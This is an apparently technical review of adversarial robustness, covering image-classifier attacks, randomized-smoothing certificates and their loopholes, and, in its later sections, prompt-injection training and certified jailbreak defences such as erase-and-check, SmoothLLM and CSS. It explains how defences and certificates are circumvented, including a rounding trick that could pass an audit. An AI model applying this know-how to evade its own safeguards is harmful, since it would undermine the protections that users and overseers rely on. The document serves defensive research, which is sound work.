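The size of the permitted sets probably explains much of why the L2 attack did far better on CIFAR-10 and worse on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation within the L∞ limit has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 permits all of them and many more. On STL-10, whose full-size images are 96 × 96 pixels, changing every number by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 5.2, so the L2 limit excludes some perturbations that the L∞ limit permits. It allows a typical change of less than 5/255 per number, compared with about 14/255 on CIFAR-10.

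S also contains perturbations that it arguably shouldn't. The radius is kept small so that the correct label stays correct, but Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A network that classified images exactly as people do would therefore score only about 90%. They also project that accuracy would level off near 90% with more training, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best network used. The standard set therefore includes some perturbations that change what a photograph shows, while still leaving out others that an attacker might use.

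Madry and colleagues became more careful in describing the class of adversaries. The preprint's abstract offers a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", and the conference version changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) initially omits this qualification and says the method makes models "robust to any class of attacks", but it later limits the claim to attacks that the attack model specifies.

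### A search that can fail

Even for attacks within S, PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss, just as a trained opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. It climbs from one starting point and may stop at a perturbation that causes more loss than nearby ones but far less than the maximum. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. If PGD fools a network on 30 images in 100, the true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack might show that it is 50%, or zero.

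Proofs that cover every perturbation in a ball give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under attack gives an upper bound. For one small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 32.24% proved and 32.64% measured.

The search fails most badly when a defence disrupts the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 can still move most values to a different multiple, so the harmful perturbations still exist even though PGD can't find them.

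Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient. Randomness in a defence can have the same effect, because the gradient differs on every attempt. Very long chains of computation can too, because the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

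Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven defences completely and the other partly by estimating a usable gradient. For a rounding step, for instance, they computed the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The attacks used only perturbations that each defence's designers had permitted, so the designers' claims were wrong even within their own comparison classes.

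Madry and colleagues' network was one of the two that did not rely on the effect. It kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.031, just under 8/255.

Several of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list follow from the rule that permitting more attacks can never improve the defender's worst case. An attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't. A larger radius should never help the defender. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. If a test gives any other result, the search for attacks has failed and the measured robustness is too high.

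### Whether the attacker moves first

The side that commits second has the advantage. A developer who already knows the attack can pick a filter that blocks that one attack and report complete success, but an attacker who already knows the filter can pick an attack that it misses.

A test on a fixed list of attacks resembles the first case. The developer may have seen the list while building the defence, and even if not, the attacks were designed for other systems. Real attackers usually resemble the second case, because they can study a system after its release. An adaptive attack tests this case, because someone designs it against a particular defence after learning how that defence works. The min-max objective also has the right order, since the perturbation is chosen for given weights. During training, though, each perturbation is chosen for the weights at that step, so training doesn't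 include a search for perturbations against the final weights.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and circumvented every one. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations. A common mistake had been to reuse an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without changing it, so that it was no longer adapted to the defence being tested.

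Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They claim that the evidence for the defences was inadequate, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

They also found that many defences combining a new component with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component prevents the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

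### Current results for image classifiers

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, the best network on RobustBench is the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under the best known attack. The leaderboard's entry for Madry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. (This may not be exactly the network that Athalye and colleagues attacked.)

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and records a lower figure if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows three entries in which researchers added a component to an existing network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, and the neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation.

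| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under a better attack, each modified network scored lower than the network it started from. The first of the three modified networks would lead the leaderboard on its AutoAttack score, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of 186 defended networks, still names it as the most robust based on that score.

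Bunzel's 98 networks tested at this radius have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, much lower than the record. Their accuracy on unaltered images is also, on average, about 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. These methods have not solved the problem for commercial systems either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) call visual robustness "still largely unsolved" after testing current models that read both images and text.

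### Prompts and activations

Text has no obvious counterpart to a radius of 8/255. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests for the same thing may share no words. Developers have adapted adversarial training to language models in two main ways, with quite different comparison classes.

One way to find attacks is to have a second model, or some other search procedure, write prompts meant to make the first model misbehave. The developer adds the successful ones to the training data, paired with the response the model should have given. Formally, the permitted attacks might be every prompt up to some length, but training only includes prompts that the attacking model is likely to write. A prompt that it would write one time in a billion is within its support but has almost no effect on training.

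The other way, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Write h_θ(x) for the activations that a prompt x produces at some layer, and g_θ for the rest of the network. The weights should then minimize

> the average, over prompts x with desired responses y, of the maximum over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y).

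This applies the image objective to the network's activations. Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them directly, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens. The developer also doesn't need to find the prompt that causes a failure. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with harmful requests, a perturbation of the activations may cause the same behaviour, and training can then suppress it.

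The class of permitted attacks here is a ball of radius ε around the activations of each training prompt. It includes many activations that no prompt could produce, so the model may lose some ordinary performance by being trained against impossible attacks. It also leaves out any prompt whose activations are more than ε from those of every training prompt. If ε is 1, the class covers a rewording that moves the activations by 0.8 but not one that moves them by 3, even if a person would consider both changes equally minor.

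The value of ε is also harder to interpret than a pixel limit. A person can judge by eye whether a pixel change of 8 is noticeable, but can't tell from a vector of activations whether a change of 1 preserves the meaning. The attack could also, in principle, become weaker if the model's activations grew, because the same ε would then be relatively smaller. A bound over activations is therefore a bound over prompts only if there is a separate reason to think that the dangerous prompts produce activations within the ball.

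### An adversary that stopped exploring

Recent work on prompt injection shows how narrow a class of generated prompts can become. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, though they measured the adaptive rate on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

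They then tried to improve a defence with adversarial training. They expanded a collection of fixed attacks with attacks from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded whenever the agent carried out the injected instruction and still finished the user's task. The generated attacks mostly followed two templates. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the enlarged collection became more robust to attacks from the training distribution, but the success rate of one held-out family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

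Rewarding success alone naturally leads to this kind of collapse. Suppose ten strategies start out equally likely, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other nine succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies a strategy's probability by exp(its success rate) and rescales, then after 100 rounds the best strategy is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as any other. The defender then encounters almost no other strategy, although the other nine still work half the time.

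An attacker that found the true maximum over prompts wouldn't need variety, because it would switch to the next strategy once the defender had learned to resist the best one. Here the researchers generated the attacks before training the defender on them, so nothing made the attacker switch.

He et al. conclude that this training "fails to improve robustness against held-out attack strategies", although the average success rate across all the held-out fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the rate against a new adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Part of this drop may come from the model becoming less capable. It completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 61.9%, and an agent that often fails at what the user wants may also fail at what the attacker wants. The training transferred to some new attacks, but the model got worse on one family of attacks, and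 a worst-case guarantee that covers that family can be no stronger than the model's robustness to it.

### The case for transfer

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that no training set contains every attack, but no training set contains every photograph of a horse either, and networks still recognize new horses. Whether robustness carries over to new attacks is an empirical question, and in some cases it does.

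The evidence is strongest for transfer between search methods within the same perturbation set S. Madry and colleagues suggested robustness to a "first-order adversary", one that relies on gradients, as a natural guarantee. This in effect assumes that a network which resists PGD will resist other gradient-based attacks too, and the assumption has held up well. Their approach scored 47% in 2018 and still scores 44% against a stronger suite of attacks, while most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested alongside it failed. Bartoldson and colleagues note that PGD with 40 steps usually gives accuracies only about one percentage point above AutoAttack's. For the ordinary adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, the best known attack lowers the AutoAttack score by at most 0.13 points. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier also did as well against two L∞ attacks it had never seen as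 against the one it trained on. Its failures came from a larger set of perturbations.

For language models, the strongest evidence comes from He and colleagues' defence, RETA. It trains the agent to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't change however often they reword an injection. Adding this reasoning to the earlier training cut the success rate of held-out fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and of the adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%.

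RETA also rewards the training attacker for strategies that earlier attacks don't explain. The evidence for this reward is weaker. Over one training run with it, the success rate on a held-out family fell from 50% to 20%. Over one run without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The runs ended only five points apart, and they started 30 points apart.

The complete system kept each of six adaptive attacks below a 10% success rate, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. This is impressive because the training attacks targeted only the undefended model, while the test attacks adapted to the defended one. But if each attack ran on 40 cases, as in the earlier comparison, the averages amount to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts on each model. An attack that fails 40 times out of 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%. The test attackers could observe only the agent's behaviour,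 not its weights. He and colleagues also ran these tests on their own defence. The designers of nearly all thirteen earlier defences had done the same before Tramèr and colleagues circumvented them.

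## Randomized smoothing: what a certified radius covers

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks, which can miss some, with a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance of an input changes the prediction. That distance, the certified radius, can be much smaller than the phrase "certifiably robust" suggests. For large image classifiers, researchers mostly use randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put into its standard form.

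### The method

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, such as an ordinary neural network. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise is added to x. The noise changes each of the image's values (on a scale from 0 to 1) by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Nobody can compute f's probabilities under noise exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples:

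1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Use this count to compute pA, a lower bound on the true probability of A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. Use pB = 1 − pA as an upper bound on the probability of any other class.
5. If pA is above one half, return A with the certified radius R below. Otherwise abstain.

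> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 · (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The guarantee is then

> for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, g(x + δ) = A.

The comparison class is a ball around one image, and it measures distance by the L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance).

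### Why the radius holds

Changing the image from x to x + δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class can't change much.

The proof works out how different the results could be. In the example, f returns A for at least 99% of the cloud around x, and nothing else is known about f. The worst f that fits this description puts its other 1% where the moving cloud will reach it soonest, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary is 2.33σ, or 1.16, away from x. After the image has moved a distance d towards it, the probability of A is still at least

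> Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This comes to 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and g's prediction may change.

The theorem therefore takes a worst case over classifiers as well as over perturbations, so it needs no assumptions about the network's design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about f, since for any δ longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its prediction. A real network is rarely that worst classifier and may well keep its prediction under perturbations outside the ball, but counting votes isn't enough to prove this.

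### How small the ball is

An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can change any one of them over its full range, from 0 to 1. If the attacker instead changes every value by the same amount c, the distance is c · √150,528, or about 388c, so c has to stay below about 0.003. That is about 0.8 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Raising every value by a single step, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius.

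The noisy copies are typically about 194 away from the original, 167 times the certified radius. The certified radius is so much smaller because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one direction, while random noise is spread over 150,528. Along any single direction, the noise typically moves the image by only σ, or 0.5.

On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows every value to change by 5.3 steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can compensate because they tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable. This helps only up to a point. To cover every change of up to 8 steps per value, the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10, an ImageNet certificate would need a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the radius R is only about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full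 range of a pixel value.

Other certificates for L∞ attacks are not much better. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that converting the Euclidean radius in this way can give state-of-the-art L∞ certificates.

### What "certifiably robust" leaves out

The guarantee applies only to g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f because it is much faster has no guarantee. In 2019, certifying g's prediction on one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes a method that is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still lists the large number of runs as the drawback of the standard approach.

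Predicting a class without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, though g then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can bring the vote so close to even that the procedure usually abstains. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote keeps a margin. In the example, A keeps at least 63% of the vote up to a distance of 1, and a thousand copies would normally be enough to detect that majority.

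Each certificate also covers only one input. A certificate for one photograph of a horse gives no information about another photograph, even one of the same horse.

Sampling error can also make a certificate wrong. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones. This is the easiest gap to narrow. Cutting the chance to one in a hundred million, with the same 100,000 copies, lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

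The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a number, adds it back, and checks whether the result exactly equals the original. Because of rounding, noisy copies of 210/255 always pass, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. Standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

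Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on a thousand CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an audit on a known test set. They also give a corrected procedure that requires almost no extra computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so rounding seems dangerous mainly when someone deliberately exploits it.

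A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and its most important omission is whether the prediction is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and names the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, this classifier gives every image a certified radius of 0.34.

### Certified accuracy

In experiments, researchers deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen r. They can measure this because the test images are labeled. The table shows results on ImageNet.

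| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoiser and specially tuned classifier (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues. The 2022 improvement is from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, the denoiser and the classifier can together count as f.

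But denoisers make mistakes, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the mistakes most likely to mislead it (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Their figures are among the highest published, but they come from only 100 images, so a figure of 74% could be off by about nine points either way, and their lead at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. At radius 3, their method clearly beats the 2022 denoising method, but its lead is less clear over an older method without a denoiser, which Carlini and colleagues list at 23.4%.

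Each row of the table gives the best figure at each radius, and these come from several classifiers, of which a developer can deploy only one. The 2019 row uses noise of σ = 0.25 for the smallest radius, 0.5 for the middle two and 1 for the largest. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. The classifier behind the 12% figure correctly labeled only 44% of unaltered images.

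*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by using a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. An attacker might target that choice, so the method certifies it too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add. Sun, Mao and Vechev report gains on ImageNet of about 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5.

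*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling error by building networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate as the input changes. A prediction with a large enough margin is then certain to hold within a given distance, and no noisy copies are needed. But the paper's largest ImageNet model, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019.

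### Wrong labels with valid certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows that an attacker can produce a misclassified image with a large certified radius. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the right label in advance, so the attack can fool anyone who treats a large radius as a sign that an image is safe. The paper's Shadow Attack searches for a perturbation that makes f assign the same wrong class to hundreds of noisy copies of the altered image. It penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently, but it doesn't limit the perturbation's L2 norm. The resulting changes in light and shade are smooth and look natural, but their L2 norm is large.

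In one case, the attack altered a picture of a black swan so that it was classified as a "hook" with a large certified radius. In another, the altered image had a radius of 0.24, while the original had only 0.13. Both certificates in the second case are true. The two balls can't overlap, because g assigns a different class in each, so the altered image must be at least 0.37 from the original. This does little to limit the attack, since changing every value of an ImageNet image by a quarter of an intensity level covers the same distance.

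On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels tested (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5). The paper describes this as its general result, but its ImageNet figures are mixed. At σ = 0.25 the averages were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and at σ = 0.5 the altered images had a much smaller average radius (0.38 against 0.61). A filter that rejected images with small radii would have caught some of these altered images. However, the ImageNet attack targeted only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each image, so a fuller search might find altered images with larger radii. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, but call this "only a heuristic, with no theoretical backing".

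The theorem still holds, because the altered images lie outside the balls around the originals. But the attack shows that a change can go unnoticed without being small in Euclidean distance.

### What a later attack can't undo

The strongest argument for certificates is that uncertified defences often fail against later attacks. Better attacks defeated most of the 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, and they have lowered the scores of some recent leaderboard entries. Apart from sampling and rounding errors, no attack inside the radius can reduce the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about f and g, including σ.

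Attacks on images are also a current problem. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ordinary PGD attacks prepared on public models. Using techniques about a decade old, they succeeded in 22–100% of attempts to make the models misidentify people or to evade content filters. A certificate would have helped only against perturbations inside its ball, and a ball of radius 1.16 excludes a change of one step to every pixel.

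Cullen and colleagues agree that any certificate still makes a model somewhat more secure, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections, and they warn of "security theater". Their objection is to how people describe and use certificates, and it doesn't show that the theorem is wrong. A developer who has an independent reason to think that attackers must stay within the ball, such as a physical limit on how they can interfere with a sensor, gets exactly the protection stated in the theorem.

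They also warn that publishing the certified radius helps attackers narrow their search, because every successful perturbation must be at least that long. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

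## Certificates for language models: edits, radii and assumptions about the attacker

Randomized smoothing certifies an image classifier against every change smaller than some radius. Researchers have tried to do the same for language models, usually to keep a model refusing harmful requests when an attacker alters the wording. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Their certificates are stated in numbers of edits instead of Euclidean distance, and some also depend on assumptions about how attacks behave.

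### Small edits and small changes of meaning

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Changing one letter in "this drug is now safe for children" can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the claim. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still keep the meaning.

Image attacks tend to be small because attackers want them to go unnoticed. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that attacks on a chat model need not be small, because the attacker is the user, who has no reason to hide the change and can add more text than the original request contained.

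Papers therefore define the class by a count, such as the number of characters or tokens replaced, or the maximum length of the added text. These limits are precise but exclude much of what attackers do. Most of the jailbreaks surveyed in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rework the whole prompt instead of a few tokens.

### Erasing the added text

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the method runs the filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method labels the original prompt harmful.

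If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a request that the filter would flag, one of the shortened versions of the prompt is exactly the original request, so the method must flag the prompt. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker chose the suffix or how the filter reacts to strange text. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably detects 92% of a set of 520 harmful prompts, because the filter flags that share without any suffix.

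The guarantee doesn't weaken as d grows, but the method becomes slower and wrongly flags more harmless prompts. Erasing the end of "How do I kill a process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill", which a filter might well flag. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Covering tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt requires far more checks, with 166,751 versions to check for a 100-token prompt and only three inserted tokens.

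With a deterministic filter, the class consists of every prompt made by adding at most d tokens to a request that the filter flags. These are exactly the prompts that the method labels harmful, so a "safe" label shows only that a prompt is outside the class. A harmful request is also labeled safe if it is worded in a way that the filter doesn't flag.

### SmoothLLM's assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing more directly, using random characters instead of Gaussian noise. It makes N copies of a prompt, replaces a random share of the characters in each, and collects the model's response to every copy. A classifier judges which responses are jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority.

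Its certificate concerns a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix S. The suffix is "k-unstable" if, for every string S′ of the same length,

> the attack with S′ in place of S fails exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k positions.

Robey and colleagues use the lengths of the request and suffix, the number of replaced characters, and k to calculate how often the majority vote blocks the attack.

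In image smoothing, the theorem holds for any classifier that produced the observed votes, and the attacker is limited only by distance. SmoothLLM's certificate instead depends on an assumption about how the model reacts to altered versions of the attack. It covers suffixes of any length, but only if they stop working after k changes. It doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that still works after k changes, even if that suffix alters the prompt no more than a covered one.

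Taken literally, the assumption is even stronger than it looks. If two suffixes of the same length both work for the same request and differ in at least k positions, neither is k-unstable, because changing those positions in one produces the other, which still works.

Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and base it on experiments in which random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters could push the success rate below 1%. In their tests of the defence, using two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. These results don't depend on the assumption, but they apply only to the attacks tested. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call the certificate "silent" when the assumption fails. They tested 100 jailbreaks in ordinary prose on six open models, and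 the average success rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by measuring attack success as the number of changed characters grew. If every suffix were k-unstable for the same k, success would drop to zero at k. Instead it declined gradually and levelled off. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

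> success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. Attacks that rely on persuasive wording declined more slowly and generally levelled off higher.

Their replacement, "(k, ε)-unstable", requires only that an attack fail with probability at least 1 − ε when random replacement changes k or more characters of the suffix. This also deals with the problem of the two suffixes, since random edits will almost never turn one into the other. The probability α that a single copy defeats the attack then satisfies

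> α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k),

where X is the number of suffix characters among those selected for replacement. The bound gives no credit for copies with fewer than k selected suffix characters. Setting ε to zero gives essentially the original certificate.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example has a prompt of 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix. SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters in each copy, so on average ten fall in the suffix. According to the fitted curve, six changes to the suffix are enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. The chance that at least six of the 24 fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. The table shows the result for a vote of ten copies, where a tie counts as a successful defence.

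| ε | Attack fails on one copy, at least | Vote of ten blocks the attack, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original assumption) | 97.8% | all but 1 time in 44 million |
| 0.05 | 92.9% | all but 1 time in 48,000 |
| 0.5 | 48.9% | 59.6% |
| 0.8 | 19.6% | 3.0% |

The table shows that the original guarantees are too optimistic, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe them as "overly conservative". The last row also shows that if an attack survives on most copies, the majority vote lets it through more often than a single copy would.

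The guarantee in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) rests on a similar assumption, that an attack usually fails on a single altered copy. By its theorem, a vote of ten copies will block an attack 95% of the time if the model already refuses each copy at least 89% of the time. An exact calculation lowers the required refusal rate to about 70%.

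In practice, developers estimate ε from a sample of attacks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that this must be repeated for each model and type of attack. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence, though such attackers would look for suffixes with a high ε.

The formula requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of attacks survive every edit and the rest always fail once six characters change. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%, as in the example, but voting doesn't stop the attacks that survive every edit, so the defence would block about 95% of all attacks instead of 99.998%.

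### Hiding most of the prompt

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid assumptions about how attacks respond to edits. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS), hides tokens instead of corrupting characters. It divides the input into a fixed part (the developer's instructions and the markers that separate speakers) and a changeable part (the user's text). In a step called stratified ablation, it keeps the whole fixed part and a random k of the N changeable tokens, and prevents the model from attending to the rest. The final decision to refuse or comply is the majority over 100,000 such samples. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests even when many of the words are missing.

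Keeping part of the input fixed preserves the formatting the model needs to work properly. It also narrows the class of attacks considered, because it assumes the attacker can't change the fixed part. This assumption is reasonable if the application always inserts that part itself.

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the N changeable tokens. The chance that a random selection contains none of them comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

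> ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the selection misses every replaced token, the model sees the same text as before and gives the same answer. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. If the majority answer had a share A and the other answer a share B, the majority is safe as long as

> A − B > 2(1 − ρ).

Cheng and colleagues' proof arrives at this condition, but their theorem and algorithm use A − B > 1 − 2ρ, which is weaker by 1 and is wrong. A model that refuses unless its input contains one particular word is a counterexample. In their main configuration, CSS keeps 70% of the changeable tokens. The model refuses the original prompt in every sample, so A − B is 1. If an attacker replaces one token with that word, the word appears in 70% of the samples, and the model complies by 70 votes to 30. The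 published condition would still certify the refusal, since 1 is greater than 0.4. The proof's condition requires A − B to be above 1.4, which is impossible, so it can't certify even one replacement at this setting.

Keeping fewer tokens makes a valid certificate possible. The table assumes 100 changeable tokens and a unanimous vote, which is the best case. The last two columns show results that Cheng and colleagues report. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

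| Tokens kept | Replacements the proof can certify | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

A developer can therefore have a valid certificate or a model that performs about as well as usual, but not both.

The abstract claims robustness against "all adversarial variants within a provable radius". Even with the right condition, "variants" means prompts of the same length with at most r of the user's tokens replaced by the attacker. Cheng and colleagues' problem statement also mentions insertions and deletions, but the theorem compares prompts position by position. Adding one word at the beginning shifts every later token, so it can count as a change to nearly all of them. A paraphrase usually counts as a large change too.

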